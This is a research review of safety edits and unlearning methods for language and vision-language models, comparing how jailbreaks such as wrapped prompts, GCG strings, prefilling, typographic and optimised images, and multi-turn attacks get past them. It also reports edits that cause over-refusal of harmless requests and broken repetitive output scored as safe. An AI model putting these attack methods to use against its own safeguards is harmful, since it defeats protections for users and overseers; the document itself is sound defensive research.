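An image and a text with the same meaning may not have very similar keys. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) asked models to describe the harmful content in either an image or a caption of it. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B defended against 52% of the captions about guns but only 2% of the images. In the layers where refusals of text begin, the internal states for images and their captions were much less similar than their meanings would suggest. Adding a caption's average state to the image's made the models refuse more often, especially when it was added in those layers. This is good evidence that the mismatch contributes to the problem, though a request to describe a picture of a gun is milder than most jailbreaks.

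The models also differ in how early they recognise what an image shows. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to name the object in an image from the model's internal state at each layer. The classifiers did well at every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but on LLaVA-1.5-7B they did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. EVA edits early layers, up to layer 8 in Qwen. LLaVA may therefore not recognise a picture of a bomb until after the edited layers, which would explain why the text-only edit protected Qwen better on the combined prompts. However, Venhoff and colleagues studied the recall of facts, and Wang, Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation for refusals.

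Late recognition doesn't explain why the same edit worked so well against FigStep and Hades on LLaVA. The model may start to repeat the harmful words in its answer, where they would be ordinary text tokens and could trigger the edit. One could test this by checking whether refusals on these prompts begin only after such a word.

Research on factual edits also suggests that models handle text and images partly separately. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that correcting what a model recognises in an image seldom changes its other knowledge of the same concept. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), only a small fraction of successful text edits showed up in the images the edited models generated.

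Training on text alone can protect against attacks with images. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on text to avoid harmful answers. Attack success on two sets of image-and-text prompts fell from 76% to 8% and from 38% to 2%. Training on a small set of typographic images lowered it only to 28% and 21%. The text training used far more examples than a safety edit does. It also was not limited to changing a couple of early feed-forward layers, so it may have acted at the later layers where LLaVA recognises an image's content.

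### Choosing which image token to edit

An image produces many tokens, and editing all of them would badly damage the model. EVA uses attention to choose one. It takes several sentences containing the harmful word, pairs each with the image, and records how much attention the word pays to each image token. The score for image token $m$ is the average over $N$ sentences:

$$\bar{s}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j[t_j, m]$$

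where $P_j[t_j, m]$ is the attention from the harmful word, at position $t_j$ in sentence $j$, to that image token. EVA edits the key of the token with the highest score.

The method also averages that token's key over the $N$ sentences, as it does for words, but this probably has no effect. The paper puts the image before the text, and a left-to-right model computes the image tokens before the sentence, so the key should be the same every time. To be useful, the averaging would have to cover several different images of the same thing.

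The choice of token has a large effect on how much the edit harms general image understanding. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, editing a random image token reduced attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 51% to 0%, as did editing the token EVA chose. But the random edit lowered the model's score on MM-Vet-v2, a test of general image understanding, from 56.9 to 10.4, while EVA's lowered it only to 55.5. On InternVL, editing the two highest-scoring tokens instead of one reduced attack success from 3% to 1%, but also reduced the MM-Vet-v2 score from 69.3 to 45.4. As with DELMAN's ordinary-word control, attack success alone doesn't show whether an edit is precise or ruins the model.

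In another experiment, the team restricted which part of the image EVA could edit. An edit made from images containing only words cut the success of attacks that used words in an image from 48% to 2% on InternVL. It had almost no effect on attacks that used generated pictures (14% to 13%), and combined prompts still succeeded 39% of the time. Combined prompts succeeded only 9% of the time after the text-only edit, which was made from ordinary text.

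Wang, Qiu and colleagues take these results as a sign that the edits are precise, since each mainly affected the type of content it came from. The results also show a limit on blocking unseen attacks, because refusal depended on whether the harm appeared as words or as a picture. Context helped somewhat, as combined prompts succeeded 27% of the time on InternVL instead of 39% when the edited words came from an image that also contained a harmful picture.

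### Rebuilt image attacks and other categories of harm

Of the image attacks, only the one with optimised pixels depends on the target model, so the team could rebuild only that one. On LLaVA, its average success over four datasets was 63.5% before editing and 0% when the old images were replayed on the model with the full edit. When the team rebuilt the attack against that model, it succeeded 12.5% of the time, with a high of 17% on MaliciousInstruct. As with the text attacks, most of the protection remained, but the 0% result was partly due to replaying old images.

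For Qwen and InternVL, the team reused images optimised for LLaVA. On HarmBench, these attacks succeeded only 15% and 11% of the time before editing, so the fall to zero afterwards is weak evidence that the edits work. EVA's test also used only one strength of pixel change. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which repairs such models by a different method, tested several strengths and reports an average attack success rate of 12.4% on LLaVA-OneVision. Wang, Qiu and colleagues have released the edited weights of one EVA model for safety evaluation, in *EVA InternVL3.5 8B*, so other researchers can now run stronger tests on it.

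The team also ran DELMAN's six-category test on LLaVA, with Hades as the attack. They report that editing with one category reduced attack success in others, and conclude that EVA recognises malicious intent. Their experiment with parts of images counts against that conclusion, because the effect of an edit that recognised intent should not have depended so much on whether the harm appeared in words or pictures.

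A plot of the keys of the selected image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, offered as further support, shows that different categories overlap. But the keys might overlap because the images in the edit set all share one layout, a generated picture joined to an image of words. Plotting the keys of harmless images with the same layout would show whether the overlap is related to harm.

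## Unlearning twenty plain harmful questions, tested under wrappers

*Safe Unlearning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained Vicuna-7B on as few as 20 plain harmful questions, compared with DELMAN's 200. On new harmful questions inside 20 different wrappers, attack success fell from 82.6% to 7.7%. The method trains the model to unlearn harmful answers as well as to refuse. The unlearning seems to account for most of the effect, since training on refusals alone, even with 100 questions, left attack success at 68.6%.

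Unlearning means training a model to lose a particular ability or piece of knowledge. Safe Unlearning adjusts all of the model's 7 billion or so weights, rather than just one or two matrices, and does not look for a layer connected with harm. Training takes about two hours on four large graphics cards. This is a heavier intervention than the other safety edits, but it raises the same question of how far refusals learned from a few harmful prompts carry over.

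### The three terms of the training objective

Each harmful question $x$ in the edit set comes with a refusal $y_s$, written by ChatGPT, and five harmful answers $y_h$, written by a version of Llama-3-8B without safety training. The team sampled 20 harmful answers per question and kept the five that had the least wording in common. The 20 questions therefore come with 100 harmful answers. The edit set also includes ordinary questions with helpful answers, 500 of them in the main experiments.

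The loss has three terms, with $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ setting the balance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_g + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_h$$

The first two are ordinary fine-tuning. $\mathcal{L}_g$ falls as helpful answers to ordinary questions become more likely, and $\mathcal{L}_s$ falls as refusals of harmful questions become more likely. The third term pushes harmful answers down. If $r$ is the probability of a harmful answer divided by its probability before training, then

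$$\mathcal{L}_h = -\log \sigma(-\beta \log r) = \log(1 + r^{\beta})$$

averaged over the harmful answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, so the strength of the push is proportional to $r/(1+r)$. It starts at 0.5 and is down to about 0.01 once the answer has become 100 times less likely. Plain gradient ascent, the simplest way to make an answer less likely, has no such brake. It damaged the models so badly that the team left out their attack scores.

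Removing either of the other terms also damaged the model. Without $\mathcal{L}_s$, 75% of Vicuna's responses to the training questions repeated one token at least ten times in a row, compared with none under the full objective. Without $\mathcal{L}_g$, Vicuna also refused harmless questions, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general instructions fell from 68% to 33%.

### New questions inside new wrappers

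The training questions came from AdvBench. The team tested the model on 100 questions from GPTFuzzer and 217 from WildAttack, putting each one in all 20 wrappers. Eight of the wrappers were machine-written variations on handmade ones. The rest included role-play, special modes, requests split into parts and one string found by GCG. The team compared the test questions with the 20 training questions by hand and found that only 6% of the GPTFuzzer questions and 7.8% of the WildAttack questions resembled any of them.

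The table gives attack success on these wrapped questions, in percent, after training with 100 harmful questions.

| Version | Vicuna-7B-v1.5, GPTFuzzer | Vicuna-7B-v1.5, WildAttack | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, GPTFuzzer | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, WildAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 82.6 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| Refusals only (SFT) | 68.6 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 34.6 |
| DPO | 11.9 | 11.0 | 14.5 | 12.7 |
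| Safe Unlearning | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

The 7.7% result with 20 questions is for Vicuna on GPTFuzzer, where 100 questions gave 4.4%. The first 20 questions therefore produced about 75 of the 78 points of improvement. Having several harmful answers per question helped with 20 questions but made little difference with 100, so the variety of harmful answers may matter as much as the number of questions.

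An attacker could also try every wrapper on the same question. Edited Vicuna gave at least one response judged harmful to 45% of the GPTFuzzer questions, asked either plainly or in a wrapper, and Mistral did so for 70%. Vicuna's 4.4% amounts to 88 successes in 2,000 prompts, or about two wrappers for each of those 45 questions. Vicuna also gave at least one harmful response to 34% of the training questions, across all their rephrasings and wrappers.

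The true figures may be much lower. Zhang, Yang and colleagues say that many of these responses only express agreement and describe no harmful action. Their safety classifier, ShieldLM, is also only about 93% accurate on a similar test, and one false alarm among 21 responses is enough to count a question as failed.

### What training against harmful answers adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used the same questions, refusals and ordinary answers as Safe Unlearning, but not the loss term that makes harmful answers less likely. On new questions without wrappers, SFT did almost as well. Vicuna's harmful responses fell to 1% on GPTFuzzer and 1.8% on WildAttack, compared with zero on both after Safe Unlearning. The two methods differed mainly under wrappers, where more than two-thirds of attacks on Vicuna succeeded after SFT. Vicuna had apparently learned to refuse harmful questions only when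 they were asked plainly. Mistral's refusals carried over better, though more than a third of wrapped attacks still worked.

DPO, which like Safe Unlearning trains the model against harmful answers, did much better than SFT. So most of the improvement probably comes from training against harmful answers, and the particular form of Safe Unlearning's loss adds another six to eight points. DPO's scores may make it look better than it is, since it often made refusals less likely along with harmful answers and answered wrapped prompts with nonsense.

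The gap between DPO and Safe Unlearning was wider when the team ran a new GCG search on each edited model and tested the resulting attack with the GPTFuzzer questions. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded 52% of the time before editing, 30% after DPO and 1% after Safe Unlearning. On Mistral, it succeeded 87% of the time before editing, 32% after DPO and 2% after Safe Unlearning. But the search looks for a string that makes the response begin with "Sure", and Safe Unlearning directly suppresses such agreeable openings. A search aimed at some other opening would be a harder test.

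The team later retitled the paper *From Theft to Bomb-Making* and added newer and larger models. One of the added attacks, prefilling, writes the first words of the model's answer and has the model continue from there. On Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, prefilling succeeded 75 to 90% of the time before training, 76 to 91% after SFT and never after Safe Unlearning. This is evidence that training against harmful answers, unlike training on refusals alone, affects what the model does after it has started to comply. Safe Unlearning was weaker against DRA, an attack that disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it. DRA's success rate fell from 75% to 7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 76% to 14% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

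### Whether different harmful answers have something in common

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the transfer to similarities among the answers. A wrapper can make a prompt look very different, but the answers to a given question remain much alike. Answers to different questions can also overlap. For example, plans to rob a charity and to sneak into a cinema might both involve a disguise and a fake ID. Training that makes this shared content unlikely should affect every prompt that would elicit it.

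As evidence, the team examined the probability of each token in a harmful answer to the cinema question, which was not in the training set. Edited Vicuna gave very low probabilities both to steps that had appeared in the training answers, such as using a fake ID, and to steps that had not, such as carrying a fake camera. The probability of stock phrases depended on context. In one harmful answer, the probability of the opening "Here are a few ways" fell from 0.42 to about $10^{-11}$ at the tested token. In an answer about Christmas traditions, the probability of a similar opening fell only from 0.950 to 0.934.

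These results don't show that the model has forgotten anything. A model that has learned to notice a harmful answer and break off would give a low probability to every next step, even if it still knew the steps. Some responses in the GCG test fit this pattern, starting with "Sure" and then switching to a refusal. The model also kept closely related knowledge. Vicuna still gave detailed, useful answers to 98 of 100 harmless questions that the team wrote about things in the unlearned answers, such as VPNs and GPS.

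The team also plotted the model's final-layer states in two dimensions. Wrapped questions formed separate clusters from plain ones, while harmful answers to different questions grouped together, apart from harmless answers. But the harmless answers were to harmless questions, so the two groups also differed in subject. They may have differed in style too, because one uncensored model wrote all the harmful answers in the training data and GPT-4 wrote the ordinary ones. Vicuna could have partly learned to avoid the uncensored model's style, which includes openings like "A classic scheme!" A simple control would be to have the uncensored model answer harmless questions and check whether the edited Vicuna also assigns those answers low probability.

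Stronger evidence for a shared component comes from an experiment that removed weights directly. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and estimated how much each weight $W_{ij}$ contributed to them. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss on an answer by approximately

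$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx -W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

so a large increase means that the weight helps to produce the answer. They set the highest-scoring weights to zero, apart from those that mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) was enough to reduce harmful responses sharply under several jailbreaks. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random ones of similar size, did not have this effect.

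They then selected weights using answers about one kind of harm and tested the model on another, leaving out questions that involved both. Weights selected using malware answers also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, and the same held for almost all pairs of categories. The team had disabled the ability to refuse in the models used for this test, so the effect was not just extra refusal. Many of those models produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer.

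The shared component seems to be involved more in producing harmful answers than in knowing their content. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, and a little fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses. This explanation fits Safe Unlearning's results better than the idea that the method erases knowledge.

Orgad and colleagues' account may not apply to the models in the 2024 study, though. They could separate harmful responses from general ability mainly in models with safety training, and not at all in Mistral-7B-Instruct once they had disabled its refusals. Safe Unlearning worked very well on Vicuna and Mistral, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues chose because their safety was weak. On such models, it may work by adding a new behavior, breaking off and refusing, without relying on a separable set of weights for harmful answers.

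### Untested topics and harmless requests

The WildAttack scores are averages over nine categories of harm, including fraud, malware and hate speech, so they don't show which topics the training failed to reach. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had also removed questions from controversial categories, such as legal opinions, because their safety is hard to judge. Safe Unlearning's low average therefore covers only the clearer kinds of harm, and a breakdown by category would be useful even for those.

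The models also refused more harmless requests after unlearning. XSTest includes 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and training with 100 harmful questions raised Vicuna's refusal rate on them from 8% to 24% and Mistral's from 3.6% to 19.6%. SFT raised the rates further, to 30% for Vicuna and 26.4% for Mistral, so the extra refusals probably come from the refusal examples rather than the unlearning term. The 98 useful answers about VPNs and similar subjects are consistent with this, since those questions don't sound dangerous.

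As with DINM, neither the ordinary questions in the training data nor the harmless test questions had wrappers, so the model may have learned to refuse all wrapped prompts, even harmless ones.

The check on related knowledge is also small. *RippleBench* (2025) tests such knowledge more thoroughly in biology, with over 350,000 questions arranged by distance from the unlearned topics. It evaluates eight other unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct.

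### Later tests by other groups

In an outside test, Safe Unlearning had a much smaller effect. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for comparison with their own method. These are their attack success rates, in percent:

| Attack | Llama-2, unedited | Llama-2, Safe Unlearning | Llama-3, unedited | Llama-3, Safe Unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
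| GCG, AdvBench | 11.5 | 4.4 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| AutoDAN, AdvBench | 20.8 | 6.9 | 18.7 | 7.1 |
| Mix of six methods | 21.2 | 13.5 | 16.4 | 15.7 |

Safe Unlearning removed around 60 to 65% of successful GCG and AutoDAN attacks. Against the mix of six methods, it removed about a third on Llama-2 and almost none on Llama-3. Both models already had safety training, so the attacks that still worked on them may have been unusually hard to block. The mix's 70,000 prompts cover only 50 questions, and researchers tend to put less effort into tuning a rival method than their own. Even so, a reduction of less than one point on Llama-3 is a poor result for a method whose appeal is that it carries over to unfamiliar wrappers. JPU only reached 12.2% on that model, even though it was trained on questions from the same 50.

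Wang, Jian and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks get around unlearning by using weights that it left unchanged. They examined a model edited with Eraser, a different unlearning method. In its middle layers, the weights that successful jailbreaks relied on overlapped little with those involved in plain harmful questions. The overlap grew towards the final layers. This partly supports the shared-answer explanation, since the model processes the different prompts more similarly before it writes a harmful answer. The low overlap in the middle layers also suggests that training on plain questions could miss some of the weights that jailbreaks use there, but the team would need to repeat the analysis on Safe Unlearning to show that this caused its poor result.

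In *SafeLLM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used unlearning to locate and suppress the parts of feed-forward blocks that produce harmful answers in Vicuna, LLaMA and GPT-J. They also report better protection against unfamiliar attacks, with the models more robust to them than after SFT or DPO.

Research on unlearning facts is less encouraging. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) took models that had unlearned facts about well-known people in one format and tested them with simple questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple choice. The models could often still recall the facts in formats that the training had not used. If the same is true of harmful answers, Safe Unlearning should be weakest against wrappers that change the form of the answer, for example by asking for a story or code instead of a list of steps. Three of the 20 wrappers used to test it restrict the wording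 or format or hide the question in a harmless task, but the published scores average them with the rest.

The choice of method also affects whether a wrapper can bring unlearned knowledge back. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) rewrote multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity as role-play, stories and other wrappers. One method, which steers the model's internal states without changing its weights, had lowered accuracy to 30%, but the wrappers raised it to between 33% and 42%. The paper's own method, SSPU, stayed at or below 25% on all four sets of wrapped questions. However, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* used attacks adapted to the edited models and recovered most of the capabilities that unlearning had supposedly removed.

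## Harmful requests spread over several turns

No one appears to have published a test of a few-prompt safety edit against a multi-turn attack, in which a user spreads a harmful request over several messages that may each look harmless. The tests of DINM, DELMAN and EVA scored the edited model's responses to single prompts. Dong and colleagues checked whether such edits were robust to training settings, repeated editing and changes of language, but not to conversation. Wang, Weng and colleagues tested their edited models in conversation using MT-Bench, but only to measure usefulness.

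Lu, Liu and colleagues came closest to such a test in *X-Boundary* (2025). They applied Safe Unlearning to three models, and the average success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 50.5% to 18.4%. But the training data included examples built from multi-turn attacks. After the training, one of the models also refused 70% of harmless requests.

The rest of the evidence comes from other defences that change a model's weights. Most of those trained only on single prompts lost nearly all their effect in multi-turn conversations.

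### Why an edit might not carry over

EVA relies on the assumption of Wang, Qiu and colleagues that every attack refers to a harmful concept, but in a conversation the last message may contain no harmful word. The word may appear several messages earlier, only in one of the model's replies, or not at all. If it never appears, there may be no key close to an edited one, so the edit may have little effect.

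If the word did appear earlier, the edit still changes the vector at that position, and later tokens can use it through attention. But DELMAN stores nearly the same value for the word whether its use is harmful or not, so later layers must distinguish the two uses from the surrounding text. In a conversation that starts with innocent questions, that text may resemble harmless use more closely.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, worked out when single-turn training is guaranteed to help in conversation. Let $Q$ be the probability that the model's next token is unsafe. Suppose training divides $Q$ by at least $e^{\Delta}$ at a training prompt $\bar{c}$. Suppose also that, in a conversation $c$ with the same harmful intent, $Q$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as high for the trained model, and at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as low for the original one. Then

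$$Q_{new}(c) \le e^{\varepsilon}Q_{new}(\bar{c}) \le e^{\varepsilon-\Delta}Q_{base}(\bar{c}) \le e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}Q_{base}(c)$$

The guarantee is useful only if $\Delta > 2\varepsilon$. For example, if training makes unsafe tokens 100 times less likely and the conversation shifts the probabilities by a factor of 3, at most 9% of the original risk remains. If the conversation shifts them by a factor of 10, the bound rises to 100%, so no reduction is guaranteed. The result also covers only conversations whose intent matches a training prompt, so it guarantees very little for an edit made from one prompt.

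A conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If a model has at least a 5% chance of giving an unsafe reply at each turn, it has at least a 40% chance of giving one or more unsafe replies in ten turns.

### Defences trained only on single prompts

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on Llama-3-8B. The paper's own method, DOOR, trains the model not to produce harmful answers, and to refuse even after it has begun one. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the words that matter most in a refusal. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

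| Version | GCG | Prefilling | Multi-turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 30.7 | 54.7 | 52.1 |
| SFT | 14.3 | 7.1 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 21.0 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 9.3 | 5.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 9.3 | 3.4 | 44.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 4.5 | 33.8 | 21.3 |

SFT, DPO and DOOR all worked well against single-prompt attacks but barely helped against multi-turn ones. The multi-turn scores match whole-number counts out of 94, which suggests that there were 94 test cases and that each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Even W-DOOR's improvement could therefore be chance. DOOR's result suggests that Safe Unlearning may also do poorly against multi-turn attacks if it is trained without multi-turn data, because both methods use the same kind of loss term to make harmful answers less likely.

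Circuit breakers, which interrupt a model's harmful internal states, kept much more of their effect. The comparison is slightly uneven because Zhao and colleagues downloaded an already trained circuit-breaker model but trained the others themselves.

The same downloaded model did much worse in a test by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), reported in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They ran 20 automated attacks for each of ten harmful goals, allowing up to ten turns and ten retries. The attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With about 200 attacks per model, the margin of error on that ten-point difference is also about ten points. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average of 3.8% on unfamiliar single-turn attacks. Some of the gap between 21% in the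 earlier test and 54% in this one may come from the retries, the choice of goals and the automated judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the judges' verdicts did not always match the paper's definition of success.

In a larger comparison in *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with seven existing methods, using the same 400 single-turn examples for each, and ran seven multi-turn attacks. The attacks' average success rate was 59.9% before training and between 58.9% and 61.7% afterwards. These differences are so small that the methods are best described as having no effect, though five of them left the model slightly worse. All seven made Qwen-3.6-27B less safe, by 8 to 12 points.

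TRACE cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 59.9% to 27.1% with the same 400 examples, so single-turn data can produce a defence that works in conversation. The method compares the original model with a copy that has lost its ability to refuse, and uses the difference to determine which words of a refusal to emphasise. Without this weighting, attack success rose to 50.4%. Adding it to DPO lowered DPO's rate from 58.9% to 41.3%.

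Extra caution explains only part of TRACE's advantage. At TRACE's default setting, the model refused 17% of the safe questions in XSTest, up from 5%. At a milder setting, it refused 12%, about the same as with W-DOOR. Multi-turn attacks then succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 59% for W-DOOR.

The published tables give the same seven multi-turn scores for the original Llama-3.1-8B and the original Qwen-3.5-27B, so at least one set must be wrong. The comparison between TRACE and the other trained versions of Llama doesn't depend on the original Llama's scores. One attack remained very effective on some models, succeeding 77% of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B trained with TRACE.

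### How a model represents its own answer

Bullwinkel and colleagues also investigated why circuit breakers fail in multi-turn conversations. They trained classifiers on the model's internal states to distinguish harmful from harmless single-turn answers, and the classifiers were over 99% accurate on new examples. They then took the final harmful answer from each of five successful multi-turn attacks and classified its tokens repeatedly, giving the model more of the preceding conversation as context each time. The answer's text stayed the same, but the share of tokens classified as harmful tended to fall as they added turns. In most cases, much of the drop came with the first added turn.

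An edit that depends on the model's internal representation of harm could therefore get a weaker signal in a conversation, even when the model's output is clearly harmful. This would matter most for edits to late layers, such as DINM's. The classifiers used the last layer of the original model and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the circuit-breaker model, so they don't show what happens to the keys in layers 7 and 8, which DELMAN edits. The evidence is also limited to five conversations, all from one type of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the classifiers may have detected some other difference between conversations and single prompts.

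### Adding multi-turn examples

Lu and colleagues trained circuit breakers twice, once on single-turn data alone and once with examples from multi-turn attacks added. They trained the other methods only with the added examples. The table averages their results over Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. It shows the percentage of plain harmful requests the models answered, the success rate of three multi-turn attacks, and the percentage of harmless requests the models refused on four benchmarks.

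| Version | Plain harmful requests | Multi-turn attacks | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original models | 31.5 | 50.5 | 9.9 |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data only | not reported | 28.7 | 18.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 6.5 | 10.9 | 37.2 |
| SFT | 4.6 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| DPO | 5.7 | 22.4 | 26.7 |
| Safe Unlearning | 6.0 | 18.4 | 46.0 |
| X-Boundary | 6.4 | 12.4 | 15.5 |

On plain requests, all five methods did about equally well. In conversation, attacks succeeded twice as often against DPO as against circuit breakers, and the plain requests gave no hint of this. (Lu and colleagues did not run single-turn jailbreaks on these models.)

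The added examples cut the success of multi-turn attacks on circuit breakers from 28.7% to 10.9%, but they doubled refusals of harmless requests, so some of the gain may come from over-refusal. X-Boundary avoided most of these extra refusals. It adds helpful answers to 500 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, along with a loss term that keeps the model's internal states for those answers away from its states for refusals. Models trained this way refused fewer harmless requests than circuit breakers trained on single-turn data alone.

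The gap did not close completely, and the test probably overstates the benefit of the added data. All the added examples came from ActorAttack, one of the three attacks in the test, although Lu and colleagues used data filtered to avoid overlap with the test questions. ActorAttack's average success rate against circuit breakers fell from 48.5% to 15.7%. The other two attacks supplied no training data, and their average success rate still fell by more than half, from 18.8% to 8.6%.

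For circuit breakers, Lu and colleagues added single-turn examples, each pairing a question with a harmful answer that a multi-turn attack had drawn from another model. The improvement must therefore have come from the content of these examples or from having more data, not from training on long conversations. This fits Zhang and colleagues' shared-answer explanation of Safe Unlearning. To rule out the effect of more data, Lu and colleagues would have had to add the same number of ordinary single-turn examples.

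Models that accept images show a similar pattern. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) tested four existing safety methods and found them fragile when the harmful intent was spread over several turns. According to *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), models trained on single-turn data lost over 40% of their safety in multi-turn tests, while training on conversations improved safety in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

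### How far these defences resemble edits

The weight changes in *X-Boundary* are fairly close in form to a safety edit. All four existing methods that Lu and colleagues tested used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's matrices and adds to each the product of two much thinner ones. The added matrices had ranks between 8 and 32, where rank is the number of independent directions the change can use. DELMAN's update is also low-rank. Each edited word contributes at most one direction, so editing 200 words gives a rank of at most 200.

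The methods differ more in scope. Lu and colleagues put circuit breakers' additions in every layer of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and trained for 180 steps of 16 examples each, while DELMAN changes two matrices using 200 questions. TRACE used only 400 examples but adjusted all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights.

The methods also differ in what they train on. Circuit breakers train on the model's internal states during a harmful answer, which the model has to write however the user asks for it. DELMAN trains on a word in the question, which a user may never type. I would therefore expect DELMAN to do worse in multi-turn conversations than circuit breakers trained on single-turn data, which removed a little over 40% of successful attacks in Lu and colleagues' tests. This is a guess, but a fairly small experiment could check it.

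### An experiment on edited models

The experiment would compare four versions of one model, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: one edited with DELMAN, one edited with DINM, one given DINM's suffix but no edit, and one trained as a circuit breaker on the same questions as DELMAN. Each version would get the same set of about 400 new harmful questions, with each question asked plainly, inside a wrapper and over several turns of conversation. The attacks would be built afresh against each version. One judge would score all the responses, and human graders would check a sample. With 400 conversations per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be at most about seven percentage points.

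Many existing sets of multi-turn attacks are small or narrow, so the choice of questions matters. *MultiBreak* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for this and offers a larger, more varied collection that could supply the harmful goals.

The DELMAN researchers should sort the conversations by whether an edited word appears in the last message, only in an earlier one, or nowhere. They should also calculate how much of the correction each token receives in layers 7 and 8. If the edit fails only when the word is missing, it depends on vocabulary, and adding more words might help. If it fails when the word is present and its key still receives most of the correction, the later layers must be overriding the refusal, and adding more words would not fix that.

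Each harmful conversation would need a harmless counterpart of the same length on the same subject, because a model that refuses both has not learned to recognise the harmful intent. Another version of the DELMAN edit could take its words from the harmful answers that multi-turn attacks produce, instead of from the questions. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this version might carry over better, and it would still change only two matrices.

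## Edits that look successful because the output is broken or everything is refused

A model can respond safely to every harmful prompt without recognising harm. It could answer every message with "Car. Car. Car.", or refuse every message, including harmless ones such as a request for a soup recipe. SafeEdit's safety measures penalise neither fault, so either model's protection would appear to carry over perfectly to new questions and new attack prompts. Researchers have found both faults in models edited with DINM, sometimes in the same response.

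### Broken output that passes as safe

Dong and colleagues call the first fault pseudo-detoxification. The "car" response is their example, given to a wrapped question about hacking a cash machine.

They measured the problem with 50 items from SafeEdit and six models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B. They edited each model with DINM and FT-M, a version of FT-L that works better for longer responses. For both methods, they tried 1 to 15 training steps and five learning rates (which set the size of each step), from 0.00001 to 0.001. A detector searched the responses for repetition, such as one token dominating the text or a loop at the end. They set it to catch only extreme cases, so it could miss text that is meaningless but varied.

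With DINM at a learning rate of 0.0005 and ten steps, unsafe responses almost disappeared, but the output of Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B was almost all repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe responses without noticeable repetition.

Larger learning rates and more steps generally reduced unsafe responses but increased repetition. On Mistral-7B, high learning rates removed nearly all unsafe responses but made the output highly repetitive. At low rates, unsafe responses fell gradually, then levelled off with many remaining. FT-M showed a similar trade-off, even on Qwen2-7B, so that model's resistance to repetition also depended on the editing method.

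One plausible reason for the trade-off is that every token passes through the matrix that DINM trains. A small change to this matrix can make a refusal likely after a particular kind of prompt, but a large change may make the same few words likely after any text, so that the model keeps repeating them.

DINM can also suppress harmful answers without breaking the model. Two human annotators judged 88 of Qwen2-7B's responses to 100 English attack prompts unsafe before editing and 3 afterwards. The automatic judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, counted 84 and 7. However, Dong and colleagues chose Qwen2-7B for this check because it repeated itself least, so the good agreement is little evidence of how Gemini handles broken text.

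### Counting repetition as failure

Defence success counts repetitive responses as successes. Dong and colleagues replaced it with the number of failures, which includes both unsafe and repetitive responses. If an edited model gives 2 unsafe responses, 40 repetitive ones and 8 proper refusals, its defence success is 96%, but 42 of its 50 responses are failures.

For each model and method, the team then chose the learning rate and number of steps with the fewest failures. For DINM, they chose 13 steps at 0.0005 on both Qwen models and 14 steps at 0.0001 on Llama2-7B. On Mistral-7B, the best compromise was only two steps at 0.00005, a very weak edit that probably left many unsafe responses in place.

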